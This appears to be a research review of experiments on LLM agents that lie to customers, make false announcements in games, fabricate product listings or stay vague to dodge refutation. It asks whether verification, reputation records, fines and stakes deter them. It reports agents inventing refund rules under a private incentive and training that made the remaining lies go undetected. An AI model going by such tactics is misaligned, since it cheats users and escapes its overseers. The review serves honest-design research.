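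In one case, a customer closing an account wants a refund to their card and is entitled to it under the policy. The agent reads in a private note that the company wants to cut cash refunds and that paying one will count against the agent's record. Although the note contains no instruction to lie, some agents invent a rule that customers closing their accounts can have only store credit.

The tests cover 18 models and eight kinds of business, including airlines, health insurance and debt collection. Another language model plays the customer. It can always look up the policy, but the researchers vary how trusting it is, which affects how often it checks.

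Across all 18 models, agents lied in 24% to 25% of cases at every level of trust. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the time. The results for the 11 models that lied most show what happened to the lies:

| | Distrustful customers | Trusting customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the agent lied | about 38% | about 38% |
| Lies that the customer detected | about 72% | about 32% |
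| Lies that succeeded | about 18% | about 58% |

Agents lied successfully in roughly 7 in 100 cases with distrustful customers, compared with 22 in 100 with trusting customers. But the customers' distrust did not deter agents from trying to lie.

The researchers did not tell the agents that customers could check their claims, so the results do not show that checking cannot deter language models. The published instructions give the agent the company's policy, the customer's record and the private note, but do not mention the customer's level of trust or ability to look up the policy. An agent could learn about the checks only indirectly, for example when a customer questioned what it had said.

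An announcement alone might not be enough either, because the note sets no penalty for a detected lie. An agent that is caught lying and has to pay the refund is no worse off than one that paid it immediately. If the agent cared only about the incentive in the note, it would lie even if 99% of lies failed.

The models responded to incentives in their instructions. Without the private note, the researchers found false claims in at most 2.1% of cases for each model they report. If a sentence about refunds can make models lie more, one about fines might deter them from lying.

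### Records of broken promises

Agents can also check each other using a record of past lies. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a record in a game with 20 agents, all running on GPT-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whether it would attack next turn, and whom.

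The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did next. When the instructions did not mention lying, 44% of announcements were false, and when they said lying was allowed, 65% were. In most false announcements, the agent either did not carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

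These figures probably overstate lying, because some of the false announcements may have been sincere plans that the agent later changed. An agent announced its plan one turn ahead, and by the time it acted, others might have attacked it or grown stronger.

In some games, each agent saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been and could infer that they saw one about it. The overall share of false announcements hardly changed, although broken promises of peace became even rarer. One possible explanation is that a reputation for empty threats does an agent little harm, whereas a reputation for breaking peace promises could lead others to attack it. The records did reduce how often the resource ran out, from 13% of games with announcements to none. Agents can therefore benefit from knowing which neighbours lie, even if the lying continues.

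Another obstacle is that a penalty for lying has little effect on an agent that does not see its action as a lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in games where agents first announce what they will do, such as how many fish they will catch. Most of the models broke their word without recognising in their reasoning that they were doing so.

### Staying vague

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), agents running on Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of *Among Us*. In this game, one or more secret impostors kill other players, and the group meets to discuss whom to expel. If an impostor lies about where it was, anyone who was in the same room can contradict it.

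Of the statements the researchers classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Evasive statements were more common in games where the group expelled more players, but they did not make the impostors more likely to win.

Vague claims are harder to refute, so the theory would expect agents to make them when others might hold evidence. But the researchers did not compare these games with ones in which nobody could contradict an impostor. They suggest that the models' training may be responsible for the vagueness, because it discourages plain falsehoods more than evasion. Another language model classified the statements, and the results also cover innocent players, so some of the vague statements may not have been meant to deceive.

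### Do fines mean anything to a language model?

A fine deters a person who wants to keep the money. A language model has no use for money, so a fine can work only if the model pursues the goal in its instructions and connects the fine with that goal. Two experiments with simulated markets tested such penalties.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings and compete for sales. Under competitive pressure, the models had fabrication rates between 63% and 80%, even when told to be honest. The platform could not check the products and saw only complaints, which came from buyers misled by false claims and occasionally, by mistake, from satisfied buyers.

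The platform turned these complaints into a star rating, and sellers with low ratings sold less. If *r* is a seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of buyers who complain, the seller's reputation falls each round by

*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × (*D* − 0.075),

or not at all if *D* is below 0.075. The number *c* sets how harsh the rule is. Ignoring complaints below 7.5% protects honest sellers from mistaken ones. The factor of 3.6 makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Yang and colleagues chose it because they assume that buyers trust highly rated sellers more and so are less likely to notice and report a false claim. Without this adjustment, the sellers with the best ratings would risk the least by lying.

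Describing the reputation rule in the instructions alone did not make the models correct themselves, so Yang and colleagues added a short note whenever a seller's rating fell, telling the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have harmed them. Fabrication then dropped sharply in every model they tested. Sellers whose ratings stayed high no matter how much they lied never received the note and kept fabricating. A comparison in which other text appeared at the same moments suggests that the interruption alone did not cause the drop.

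The models could therefore respond to a penalty, but they needed help to connect it with their own lies. In a real market, that help would have to come from whoever runs the seller's agent, and a seller that profits from false claims has little reason to provide it. Even if an agent never learns, the platform's rule still protects buyers, because sellers with low ratings reach fewer of them.

The other experiment, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers could offer high or low quality and advertise either. In some markets, they could also attach a warrant, which was a stake backing the advertised quality. If a buyer successfully challenged that quality, the seller lost the stake and the buyer received it minus a fixed fee.

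A seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality saves on production and keeps that saving even if a buyer exposes the lie. If the saving were £4 and the stake £10, the deterrence threshold would be a 40% chance of losing the stake. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, so they know whether a challenge will succeed without spending anything on checking, which largely avoids the verifier's dilemma.

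Lei and colleagues report that sellers exploited weaknesses in a market that relied only on ratings, and that warrants reduced deception. Warrants were voluntary, so a dishonest seller could avoid the risk by not offering one. But a buyer could treat a missing warrant as a bad sign, as buyers in Milgrom's model treat a seller's silence.

Lei and colleagues cite similar evidence from two experiments with people. In a 2026 experiment by Nichols and co-authors, people who could attach warrants to what they shared passed on more true information and less false information. In a 2025 experiment by Mehta and co-authors, AI sellers cheated human buyers less when warrants were available.

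Stakes may work better than ratings because each stake backs a particular claim and the seller loses it soon after a lie. A rating falls only after enough buyers have complained, and it matters only to a seller that expects to sell again. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study which found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

Developers could also build the penalty into a model's training. KnownLieBench trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which it had given customers what they were owed, which reduced its rate of lying under the incentive from 51% to 40%. KnownLieBench then chose the training conversations according to whether another model had spotted a lie in them. This did not clearly change how often the model lied, even when the selection favoured honest conversations. But in conversations without the incentive, the share of its remaining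 lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%. Developers who use a judge's lie detection to train agents therefore also need to measure how many of the remaining lies go unnoticed.
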